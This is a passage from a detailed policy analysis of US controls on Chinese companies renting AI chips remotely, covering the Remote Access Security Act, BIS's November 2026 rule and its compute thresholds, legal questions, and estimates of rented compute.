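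That reply is reasonable for accounting software but weaker for AI models. The Commerce Department already tried to control access to two models, on doubtful legal grounds, in its June 2026 order to Anthropic. IAPS concludes that a law covering software services would in effect authorize controls on access to AI models. It sees a possible opportunity to set clear limits and reduce the executive branch's reliance on laws that fit the problem poorly. The House bill grants the power with few such limits. Under it, BIS could write to one company, make a broad finding and restrict users in allied countries.

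Some supporters may not have intended this breadth. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a co-sponsor, told the House that the bill covered "foreign persons of concern" from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That describes the Senate bill, while the House text covers all foreign persons. Congress could fix the mismatch by adopting the Senate bill's limit on which users are covered and adding subsidiaries.

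Providers also have reason to worry about a negligence standard. A company cannot easily know what a reasonable provider would check when no settled practice exists, and BIS might judge its checks years later in hindsight. The counterargument is that a knowledge standard rewards providers for asking few questions. A negligence standard would remove much of that advantage, but it would be fair only if BIS published the checks it expected and protected providers that carried them out. The bill permits such a safe harbor but does not require one.

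Compliance costs would depend more on BIS's rule than on the bill itself. A license requirement for any foreign use of a listed chip would force providers to screen thousands of small accounts, while one limited to large clusters and restricted customers would affect far fewer. The House bill sets no minimum amount of computing, so providers would have to trust BIS to choose a sensible one. The Senate bill would require the Commerce Department to report on how to reduce compliance costs, protect privacy and speed up licensing. That report could come as late as a year after enactment, possibly after the first rule.

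### What the bill would add to the November 2026 rule

The largest addition would be coverage of data centers inside the United States. The November rule requires a license to export, reexport or transfer chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's target as data centers in third countries. Suppose a Beijing company wants to rent 1,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. This exceeds the rule's threshold of 12 million, so an exporter that knows of the plan needs a license to send the chips to a data center in Malaysia. If the same chips are in Virginia, the rule does not apply because nothing is exported. The rule may even give Chinese companies a reason to rent in the United States. The bill would let BIS apply the same threshold in both places.

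The bill would also strengthen BIS's position abroad. BIS could regulate a restricted customer's access directly, so it would no longer need to treat supplying that customer as a change in the chips' end use. It could license a particular rental for a fixed period and let the data center serve its other customers freely. It could also penalize negligent providers, whereas the November rule's license requirement for sending chips to a data center depends on knowledge.

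Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the House bill covers remote access to US goods, software and technology. BIS could therefore use it to control remote access to quantum computers or chip-design software, which the November rule's license requirement for data centers does not cover. This broader coverage matters less for the immediate problem than the power over American data centers, but it would save BIS from finding a new legal argument for each technology.

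Even under the bill, providers might not know who their customers are. BIS could use a license rule to require providers to identify customers, and the separate Cloud Security Act would let providers report suspected misuse, but a well-prepared shell company could still deceive a careful provider. The bill also cannot ensure that an administration uses the power. As of August 2026, BIS had not adopted its main proposal on support for foreign militaries, more than three years after Congress authorized such controls.

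In all four cases, the result would depend on BIS making the finding and requiring a license. In Case A, either version would let BIS control the Chinese company's rental in Virginia, which the November rule does not reach. In Case B, BIS could regulate the rental in Malaysia whether the US provider used a branch or a separate subsidiary, because its power would depend on US jurisdiction over the chips. BIS could also regulate the rental in Case C, since the Singapore-owned provider's chips are under US jurisdiction, but it would find it harder to investigate and punish a foreign company. In Case D, the House bill would cover the group's foreign subsidiaries and let BIS set a low threshold or add their rentals together, while the Senate bill might miss a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. Under either version, BIS and the providers would have to discover that the subsidiaries belonged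 to the same group.

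## The November 2026 rule on chips in data centers

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licenses for the rental itself. While the bill was pending in the Senate, BIS used its existing power over chips to regulate part of the same market. It filed an interim final rule on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect on publication three days later. The rule's main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips with knowledge that they are for a data center that will supply restricted customers with more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP.

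Under section 744.24, BIS licenses the shipment of a chip or a change in its use. This did not require BIS to decide that renting out a chip is an export, so the core of its advisory opinions still stands. The customer in Beijing does not apply for a license, but a data center that wants to serve that customer may be unable to lawfully obtain chips or switch the chips it already has to that purpose.

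### Which chips, and what the sender must know

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) lists the covered items as the chips and computers in 3A090 and 4A090, some related entries whose codes end in ".z", and the associated software and technology. The .z entries cover products, such as encryption equipment, that BIS classifies elsewhere on the control list but that meet the performance tests for advanced chips. Without these entries, the rule might not cover a server with built-in encryption. The rule does not cover high-bandwidth memory, which has its own paragraph in 3A090.

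The requirement applies to shipments to any foreign country, including close allies. It depends on knowledge at the time of the transaction, which includes ignored warning signs. Suppose a server maker in Taiwan ships 2,000 H100s to a data center in Norway. If the data center has announced a large contract with a Beijing company, the server maker probably has knowledge and needs a license. The server maker doesn't need one if there are no signs of such a customer. If the data center signs up a Beijing company a year later, the data center is the one that needs a license.

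The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. This includes checking for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country, which is broader than the license requirement itself. A data center therefore has to check minority owners too, even when the customer has no parent that makes it restricted.

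### Direct and indirect access

Section 744.24 covers data centers that provide "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" a restricted customer. Direct access is the ordinary case, in which a Beijing company rents the chips under its own name. Indirect access most naturally means a sale through a reseller. The word "for" seems to cover a Singapore company that runs a training job on behalf of a partner in Shanghai.

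The provision extends beyond Infrastructure-as-a-Service to managed training platforms, which also give customers access to computing power. A provider is therefore still covered if it chooses the machines on the customer's behalf. The provision also applies to running models, since BIS wrote that it wanted to keep these chips from restricted customers for the "training or running" of advanced models. BIS's May 2025 guidance concerned only training.

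Access to a finished model is a harder case. A Beijing company that sends millions of questions to a chatbot hosted in Norway uses a lot of computing power, but it does not control the chips, and the vendor may spread its questions over many machines. A vendor that reserves a thousand H100s to run a model for that company alone looks much more like a provider of computing power.

### Counting to 12 million

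The threshold is a sum of TPP, so a provider can convert it into chips from its inventory list.

1. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,824 gives 758.3, so 758 H100s stay below the threshold and 759 exceed it.
2. AMD's MI325X has a peak speed of about 1,307.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the TPP is 1,307.4 × 16, or about 20,918. Dividing 12,000,000 by 20,918 gives 573.7, so 574 chips exceed the threshold.

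The second result fits the January 2026 rule on exports to China. According to JD Supra, that rule covers chips up to the level of the MI325X and has a TPP ceiling of 21,000. It takes at least 572 chips below that ceiling to exceed the new threshold. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so in practice the limit is 94 servers.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A restricted customer that rents 759 H100s for an hour is over the threshold, while one that rents 758 for five years is under it. At 40 percent of peak speed, the second customer could perform about 4.7 × 10^25 operations, more than 40,000 times as many as the first. Using speed makes the rule easy to apply when a contract is signed, but it also makes the rule stricter for a brief experiment than for years of steady use.

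BIS adds up the computing power that restricted customers can use at one data center or across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider supplies a Beijing company with 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Singapore, each site's TPP is about 6.3 million, well below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is about 12.7 million and the rule applies.

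Unlinked sites count separately, even when they serve the same customer. A Beijing company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, for a total of 7,000 chips and a combined TPP of about 111 million, and none of the ten would cross the threshold. As in Case D, this arrangement is better suited to running an existing model than to training a large one.

BIS's wording leaves two questions about how to calculate the sum. The first is whether to combine different customers' computing power. BIS's summary refers to computing power supplied to "companies" headquartered in the listed places, while its fuller description refers to "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at the same data center, the rule applies under the summary's wording but arguably not under the fuller description. Combining them seems more likely to be what BIS means, given the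 word "aggregate", and a careful provider would combine them.

The other question is how to count chips on shared machines. If a customer's jobs could run on any of 5,000 chips but never use more than 500 at once, the customer could be said to have access to either number. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest, which would make their chip total much easier to defend. The firm also considers the threshold and the method of aggregation key subjects for public comments.

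### Chips that change use after delivery

If a data center crosses the threshold with chips it received lawfully, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer needs a license. For example, a provider needs a license before it lets a Beijing tenant expand from 700 H100s to 800.

Section 744.24 also affects a data center's other customers, because the license requirement depends on whom the data center supplies, even if the particular chips are for someone else. Suppose a Norwegian data center already supplies 1,000 H100s to a Beijing company and orders another 50 for a Norwegian bank. On a literal reading, the exporter needs a license for the 50, since it knows they will go into a data center that supplies restricted customers above the threshold. This is another reason to serve restricted customers from a separate facility, as long as the two are not linked.

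The rule has no de minimis level, so it can cover a foreign-made product even if only a small share of the content is from the US. Morrison Foerster calls section 744.24 a "see-through" provision, because covered US-origin items stay covered after a manufacturer builds them into something else. A Korean company might sell a prefabricated data center, including the building, power supply and cooling, in which the American chips account for 8 percent of the price. The company would still need a license if it knew the data center would serve restricted customers above the threshold.

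BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule for chips made in Taiwan. The AI Diffusion Rule had extended the advanced computing version of that rule to every destination, and BIS kept the extension when it rescinded the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### License review and the exemption for recommender systems

BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it adopted in 2023 for sending advanced chips to restricted customers outside China. A Norwegian provider that wants to rent 1,000 of the newest chips to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Norway would get case-by-case review, while the subsidiary would face a presumption of denial if it wanted to own the same chips. The difference is defensible, because the provider can cut the customer off later and accept conditions on how the chips are used. But case-by-case review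 also leaves the strictness of the rule almost entirely to whoever decides the applications.

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to China's large retail and social media companies, which need a lot of computing power for their recommender systems.

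The exemption is also the hardest term to police, because it depends on what the customer runs, which the provider often cannot see. Everything else in section 744.24 depends on facts a provider can usually establish, such as how many chips it rents out and who the customer's parent is. A customer can switch the same H100s from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. A provider could ask for a written promise and watch the traffic for signs of other work, but relying on the promise alone would be risky.

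The threshold is also hard to apply when only some of a customer's work is exempt. Suppose a Chinese social media company rents 700 H100s for recommendations, which are exempt, and 100 for a chatbot, which is not. The total exceeds the threshold, but the non-exempt part is far below it. The rule exempts a category of work, which suggests that BIS would count only the 100, but a provider with such a customer would be wise to ask BIS first.

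### The 90-day deadline

If a data center was already supplying restricted customers above the threshold before November 19, BIS gave it 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

The provider must have received the license by then, not just applied for it. The EAR allow the government up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, and that period can be paused while officials wait for more information. A provider that spent its first month working out who owned its customers could easily miss the deadline through no fault of its own. A separate clause gives some chips already in transit on November 19 a further 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

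### Where the headquarters test comes from

The test for a restricted customer comes from BIS's 2023 chip rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), exporters have needed a license since November 17, 2023 to send advanced chips to such a customer anywhere outside the United States.

Exporters became unsure whether this requirement still applied after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had amended the same part of the regulations. On May 31, 2026, BIS published guidance explaining that the headquarters-based requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and had stayed in force throughout. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the non-enforcement policy covered destination-based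 requirements only when no company covered by the headquarters-based requirement was involved.

The May guidance covered chips destined for restricted companies themselves. A Malaysian data center owned by a Beijing company needed a license for a single H100, even if it planned to serve only Malaysian customers. The headquarters test did not prevent a Malaysian-owned data center from buying thousands of H100s and renting them all to the Beijing company. Section 744.24 applies the same test to the Malaysian-owned data center's customers, but only above the threshold.

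The guidance also gave a reprieve to "bona fide" data center operators whose activities were consistent with the EAR. This was of limited help to an operator with a large Chinese tenant, because the operator's question was whether that tenancy was consistent with the EAR.

### Five more countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The second main part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The requirement applies regardless of how many chips are involved or who will use them. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

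Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt only from the country requirement, and only if the exporter files reports. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American provider can receive chips in Malaysia without a license unless the exporter knows that the data center will supply restricted customers above the threshold.

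For a local provider, the country requirement may matter more than section 744.24. Each time the provider orders chips, BIS can ask about its customers and can refuse the license or attach conditions, without having to show that anyone will exceed 12 million.

BIS also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement and several license exceptions, and restored the earlier license requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Another part of the November rule makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to work for designers in certain countries without a license.

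### Data centers inside the United States

BIS refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary of the rule, but to data centers "wherever located" in its description of section 744.24. The second phrase might suggest that the rule also covers data centers in the United States, such as those in Virginia.

In nearly all cases, the rule does not cover chips in US data centers, because it still applies only to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Moving a chip from California to Virginia is none of these, nor is shipping one from Taiwan to Virginia or renting it to a Beijing customer after it arrives. A provider can therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia to a Beijing company without a license under section 744.24.

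The phrase "wherever located" could still bring some American data centers within the rule. Suppose a manufacturer sends chips to Mexico for assembly into servers, knowing that the servers will go to a data center in Virginia that gives a Beijing company access to 1,000 H100s. The shipment is an export or a reexport, and the chips are for a data center that meets the rule's description, so the rule, read literally, requires a license. An American site might also count toward the total for a foreign site linked to it. BIS probably did not intend to require a license for the shipment to Mexico, given its references to overseas data centers, and it could clarify this in a final rule.

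### The power over an operator when no chip moves

The legal basis is strongest for new shipments. BIS has long required licenses for exports when the exporter knows of a prohibited end use, and section 744.24 adds one more end use to the list.

The rule's legal basis is less secure when a data center takes on a restricted customer for chips it already has. In that case, BIS relies on its power over changes in end use, which does not depend on the chips moving. The use also takes place where the chips do the computing, even if the new user is in Beijing.

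The end use changes only when the data center begins to supply restricted customers above the threshold, so taking on a new customer is not always a transfer.

A provider could object that this change is only nominal, because a tenant it allows to expand from 758 H100s to 759 may keep doing the same work. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide independently whether that is a "change in the end-use" in the ordinary sense of the statute. BIS could reply that it already defines some end uses by capacity, as it does for supercomputers, and that any threshold has to be set somewhere. That reply seems good enough for a data center that goes from serving Malaysian banks to training a Beijing company's model, but it is weaker for a tenant that adds one server.

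The deadline for existing services has the weakest legal basis. A provider that was renting 2,000 H100s to a Beijing company on November 18 and still is on November 20 has exported nothing, and neither the user nor the use has changed, so it is unclear what transaction the license would authorize. BIS might argue that renewing the contract or moving the customer to other machines counts as a transfer, but a provider in the middle of a three-year lease might do neither. If the provider received its chips under a license, BIS may be able to rely on that license's conditions, but many providers needed no license when their chips arrived.

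The wording of the threat may reflect this difficulty. Acting without a required license usually leads to a fine or prosecution, but BIS warned these providers of "future export restrictions", a phrase it did not define. Most simply, BIS could refuse the licenses that section 744.24 requires for every new shipment of advanced chips to a data center that keeps its restricted customers. It could also put the provider on the Entity List. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS mentions such listings and temporary export prohibitions as possible consequences for foreigners involved in evasion.

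BIS can take these measures without proving that the provider broke the law, and courts rarely overturn them. A provider that hopes to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips will probably comply even if its lawyers think BIS could not compel it to. The threat matters less to a provider that plans to run its current chips until they wear out and then leave the business.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

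Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center deployments that restricted customers used remotely. One statement open to dispute is BIS's claim that, even before November, a license was necessary to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips "for" restricted companies.

Whether some past chip sales needed a license depends on the meaning of "for". If it covers only chips that a restricted company would itself receive, a Malaysian-owned provider was free to buy chips and rent them to a Beijing company. If it also covers chips that a provider bought to serve a restricted company, the provider's supplier may have needed a license in 2024 or 2025. If the supplier had no license, General Prohibition 10 could now bar anyone who knows of the violation from using, financing or servicing those chips. This could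 also affect banks that have already lent money against them.

The narrower reading is more convincing. It fits the interpretation of the advisory opinions in Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS also gave existing services 90 days to get a license, which would be odd if it had considered them illegal all along. Despite the 90-day period, an operator that falsely described its customers when buying chips, or in effect acted as a front for one of them, could still face an investigation into the purchase.

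### Who wrote the rule, and the first reactions

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to a BIS press release. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that BIS normally drafts chip rules itself and then asks other agencies for their views. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had worked on technology at the State Department, told *The Wall Street Journal* that this departure from normal practice was unprecedented. He took the press release as proof that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end" until the White House forced it to publish.

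Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused Commerce of obstructing action on chip exports. He named Megaspeed, a Singapore company that, according to TechSpot, built data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies. Megaspeed's business resembles the arrangement in Case C, and stopping it seems to have been a main purpose of the rule.

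The unusual authorship probably does not affect the rule's validity. BIS issued the rule under its own name, and ECRA gives most of the underlying power to the President, who can take advice from anyone. The authorship might matter a little in court, where judges may give weight to an agency's view partly because of its experience. It could matter more in day-to-day licensing. Applications get case-by-case review with no presumption for or against approval, so a reluctant Commerce Department could approve many of them, although other agencies also take part in the decisions.

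Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce cited ECRA as its authority for skipping the usual notice and comment before the rule took effect. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may revise the rule afterward. Section 744.24 still doesn't cover American data centers or rentals below 12 million, so the rule does not fully close the loophole for rented chips, although the press has mostly described it as doing so.

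### The four cases under the rule

In Case A, the Chinese company can keep renting in Virginia, because the provider there exports and transfers nothing. In Case B, the US provider does not need a license under the country requirement to bring chips into Malaysia. However, it or its supplier needs one under section 744.24 if the data center will supply restricted customers with more than 12 million in aggregate TPP. A service already above that level on November 19 needs a license by February 17, 2027. The same terms apply to the Singapore-owned provider in Case C, since its chips are subject to the EAR wherever they were made. That provider also needs a license for any new advanced chips it brings into Malaysia, whoever its customers are. In Case D, the group can stay outside section 744.24 by renting less than the threshold from each unlinked provider, as long as the provider's other restricted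 customers do not bring the total above the threshold.

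## What a direct control would achieve and what it would cost

The November 2026 rule controls chips on their way to data centers abroad. A direct control would require a license for the rental itself, through a new regulation or the Remote Access Security Act, and could also cover data centers in the United States. Its added effect would depend on how much computing restricted customers rent and what they would do if they couldn't rent it. Providers don't publish those figures, so most of the evidence is indirect.

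### The known rentals

Journalists have uncovered most of the named cases. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, cites a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. A month later, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports that Tencent also leases 100,000 processors from Oracle in Southeast Asia.

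All three are far above the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the threshold. Tencent's Japanese deal is about 45 times the threshold, and INF Tech's cluster is about seven times the threshold if its chips are as fast as B200s.

News reports of this kind show that a contract exists, but they rarely say how much of the capacity the customer uses, or whether the customer uses it to train new models or to rank videos. They also mostly cover large deals by famous companies, so adding up the reported deals would not give a complete total.

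Tender documents cover a different group, Chinese state-linked entities. Noah Tan counts at least eleven that sought restricted US technology through cloud services, which matches a 2024 Reuters review of Chinese tenders. A tender proves that a public body openly sought something, but not that a provider delivered it. Private companies such as Tencent don't need to publish tenders.

People in the data center industry told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many Chinese AI companies rent computing abroad to train their models, then run the finished models at home, where weaker chips are good enough. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* also reports an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director. He wrote in July 2026 that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, had trained on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. Neither the interviews nor the accusation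 measures the whole market.

Company filings contain firmer numbers, but they show where chips were billed, not where they run or who uses them. According to Caijing, Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 15 percent in late 2023 to about 22 percent, although more than 99 percent of the chips billed there went elsewhere. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data center in the Malaysian state of Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. Alibaba's name might not appear in either the chip seller's records or YTL's.

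### Estimates of the total

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that IFP put China's AI computing at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026, including about 1 million from remote access. The total also includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports and smuggled chips. IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million from remote access.

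*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) gives the rented share for 2026 as 23 percent, and *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026) gives it as 24 percent. Both figures come from IFP, so they do not independently confirm IFP's estimate.

IFP's forecast gives a rough upper limit on how much controlling rentals could reduce China's computing power. If the US government ended all rentals and the customers found no substitute, China would have 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of the forecast 8.8 million, about a third less but still more than in 2026. A direct control would account for only part of this reduction, because the November rule already covers large rentals abroad.

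The true figure could be very different. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, and IFP's estimate is close to the bottom of it. The main US cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. The upper figure is a limit on what is possible, because it in effect treats whatever US AI labs don't use as available to Chinese customers.

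Estimates of China's own computing stock also differ. IAPS states that renting 670,000 H100-equivalents would increase China's computing by 60 percent, which implies a stock of about 1.1 million. IFP's figures imply 3.6 million, excluding rentals.

Another method works backward from how much AI Chinese customers use. The result depends heavily on the share of China's installed chips operating at any moment, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes is 20 percent, within a range of 10 to 30 percent. Changing that assumption by one percentage point moves the estimate by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, so an error of five or six points would be as large as all the rentals in IFP's estimate.

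Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China through known owners or tenants. The figure rises to 63 percent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Both figures cover whole data centers, including space for ordinary servers, so they are a better guide to the region's exposure than to the number of AI chips Chinese companies rent.

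### Whether renting defeats the chip controls

The argument that a company should not be able to rent what it can't buy is strongest if the controls are meant to slow Chinese AI development generally. Rentals appear to support training, the work for which the restricted chips matter most. 정 relays reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses foreign computing. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was reportedly having trouble with a model it had planned to release in November. Both accounts are consistent with the shortage of chips inside China, though companies may find it convenient to blame delays on US policy.

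Noah Tan points out that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. A lease of 100,000 processors, however, is large enough to train one.

The argument is weaker if the purpose is to hold back the Chinese military. As Noah Tan notes, autonomous weapons and battlefield systems may need chips on site. Remote computing is enough, however, for intelligence analysis and for training the models such systems use. The customers in the largest known deals are commercial companies. Commercial models can later be used for military purposes, but the published evidence on rentals does not show how often this happens.

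Computing power is also only one input to AI development. According to ServerNews, IFP estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. IFP attributes the small gap partly to distillation from stronger models. Cutting China's computing power by a third would therefore not necessarily slow its developers by a third.

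Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) models how policy could change the gap. The table gives the ratio of computing installed in the United States to computing available to Chinese companies.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent through large US providers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce controls on rentals and smuggling, and stop H200 exports to China | 12 | 17 | 5 |

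The strict policy combines three measures, so the table can't isolate the effect of controlling rentals. The main disagreement is over whether strict controls would speed up Chinese chipmaking. The gap in 2030 is 5 both under strict enforcement with fast Chinese chipmaking and under permissive rentals with slow Chinese chipmaking. If strict controls caused the faster chipmaking, they would gain the United States nothing by 2030. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made much the same argument against tighter controls.

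That is probably not the whole effect. Beijing was already pressing its companies to use Chinese chips when they could freely rent American ones, and Chinese chipmakers are short of high-bandwidth memory and factory capacity as well as customers. A ban on rentals would give those chipmakers more reason to expand, but they would still be short of memory and factory capacity.

### Whether renting is safer than selling

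Heim and Egan argued for leaving rentals mostly open because a cloud provider, unlike a chip seller, can keep monitoring its customers and cut off their access. They added that the high cost of building data centers was already pushing AI developers to rent, and that the United States should encourage this because of its strong position in the cloud market.

In practice, hardly anyone has monitored Chinese companies' legal rentals. BIS began to map them only after the release of Kimi K3, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents is further evidence that the US government did not receive even basic totals. Providers could supply these totals from their billing records, but no general rule required them to.

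US intelligence agencies may see more than BIS does. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows them to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, and Noah Tan counts this as a possible benefit of letting Chinese companies rent. But Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centers in third countries because Washington can watch US ones more easily. If so, the customers of greatest interest have mostly avoided being watched, and the United States would lose little intelligence by banning rentals inside its borders.

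A dishonest provider can also divert the chips it rents out. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose data centers served Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The advantages Heim and Egan describe depend on a provider that wants to keep its hardware where it is.

The evidence better supports the claim that access can be cut off. Moonshot expects its model releases to slow, which it would have little reason to expect if its rented chips were as secure as purchased ones. But customers can anticipate a cutoff. Days before the November rule, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve foreign capacity, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Reuters relied on three unnamed people, who described internal discussions and approaches to data center operators but no signed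 contracts. Noah Tan also points out that the government can use the threat of a cutoff only once, because customers who have lost access will plan never to depend on it again.

Renting keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but less dependent on American providers than the argument implies. Garcia Herrero finds that 84 percent of data center capacity in the region is in shared facilities, whose owners include US private equity firms, regional conglomerates and China-linked companies. The United States controls most of this business through the supply of chips. In Rhodium's permissive scenario, Chinese companies rent through large US cloud companies, which would give US providers a stronger hold but would also give the Chinese companies much more computing power than they would have under strict enforcement.

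Dependence can also work against the United States in negotiations. Noah Tan reports that Beijing responded coolly to the offer of H200 chips, and argues that easy access to better chips abroad was one reason. Closing the rental market would make a license to buy chips more valuable to China, which would give Washington more bargaining power.

Renting is therefore safer than selling only if someone identifies the customer, limits how much computing the customer can rent and can stop the service. Most rentals before November did not reliably meet those conditions. A license requirement could impose them and still allow BIS to approve customers it considers safe.

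### Where customers would go

The most obvious way for Chinese companies to avoid the November rule is to rent computing from data centers in the United States. There is little evidence that they already do this, but the rule gives them a reason to start. A direct control would remove this option, which is its clearest advantage over the November rule. The benefit could grow as foreign leases end.

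If the control applied to all rentals of chips under US jurisdiction, customers would gain little by moving to a non-US provider, because a French or Singaporean company with Nvidia chips would need the same license as an American one. Customers would gain more by moving if the control covered only US persons, because foreign providers could avoid it by taking Americans off the contract.

Some work could shift to chips that Chinese companies may buy without a license. China Money Network reports that these companies have pre-ordered more than two million units of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a workstation processor, although Chinese regulators are examining whether companies need them. These processors suit simpler tasks, such as running finished models, and are a poor substitute for a large training cluster. They could still help indirectly, because a company that runs its chatbot on them can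 reserve better chips for training.

Chinese chips could replace more of the lost capacity over time, but supply is short. China Money Network puts supply in 2026 at 3.5 million AI chips, including about one million made abroad, against demand of more than five million. Those chips are weaker on average than Nvidia's. According to ServerNews, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will together have less than 4 percent of the computing power of those Nvidia ships. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a major Huawei site has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee.

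Garcia Herrero puts Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a competing Cambricon chip 55 to 75 percent below Nvidia's H100, while Huang, who had a commercial reason to emphasize Chinese competition, compared the Ascend 950 with the H200, a better chip than the H100. Developers who switch to Chinese chips also have to rewrite software that relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

Huawei has nevertheless begun renting out Ascend 950 clusters outside China (Amir, 2026, *Huawei is now renting out its most advanced GPU clusters*). This gives customers in other countries an alternative if US identity checks become too burdensome. For now, it doesn't add much to China's total computing power, because Huawei could have installed the same chips at home.

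The last alternative is smuggling, which IFP estimates already supplies about 22 percent of China's AI computing, nearly as much as renting. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and corporate records to trace restricted Nvidia chips through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia and a large importer. Demand seems strong, since the headline of *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s. Chinese companies that could rent legally had less reason to pay such prices, so a control on rentals would probably push some of them toward smuggled chips unless BIS also improved its enforcement against smuggling.

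### Who would pay

Southeast Asian companies are already bearing much of the cost of the November rule. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company, fell as much as 19 percent the day after BIS announced it, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). DAMAC, an Emirati company that had reportedly supplied Alibaba with Nvidia computing, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia.

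The longer-term loss is harder to judge. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) cites an unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data center project, who said that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. This is one person's guess, and part of that capacity was doubtful anyway because some operators, to lock in the price, had reserved more electricity than they needed. Data centers that mainly serve social media and online shops may lose less.

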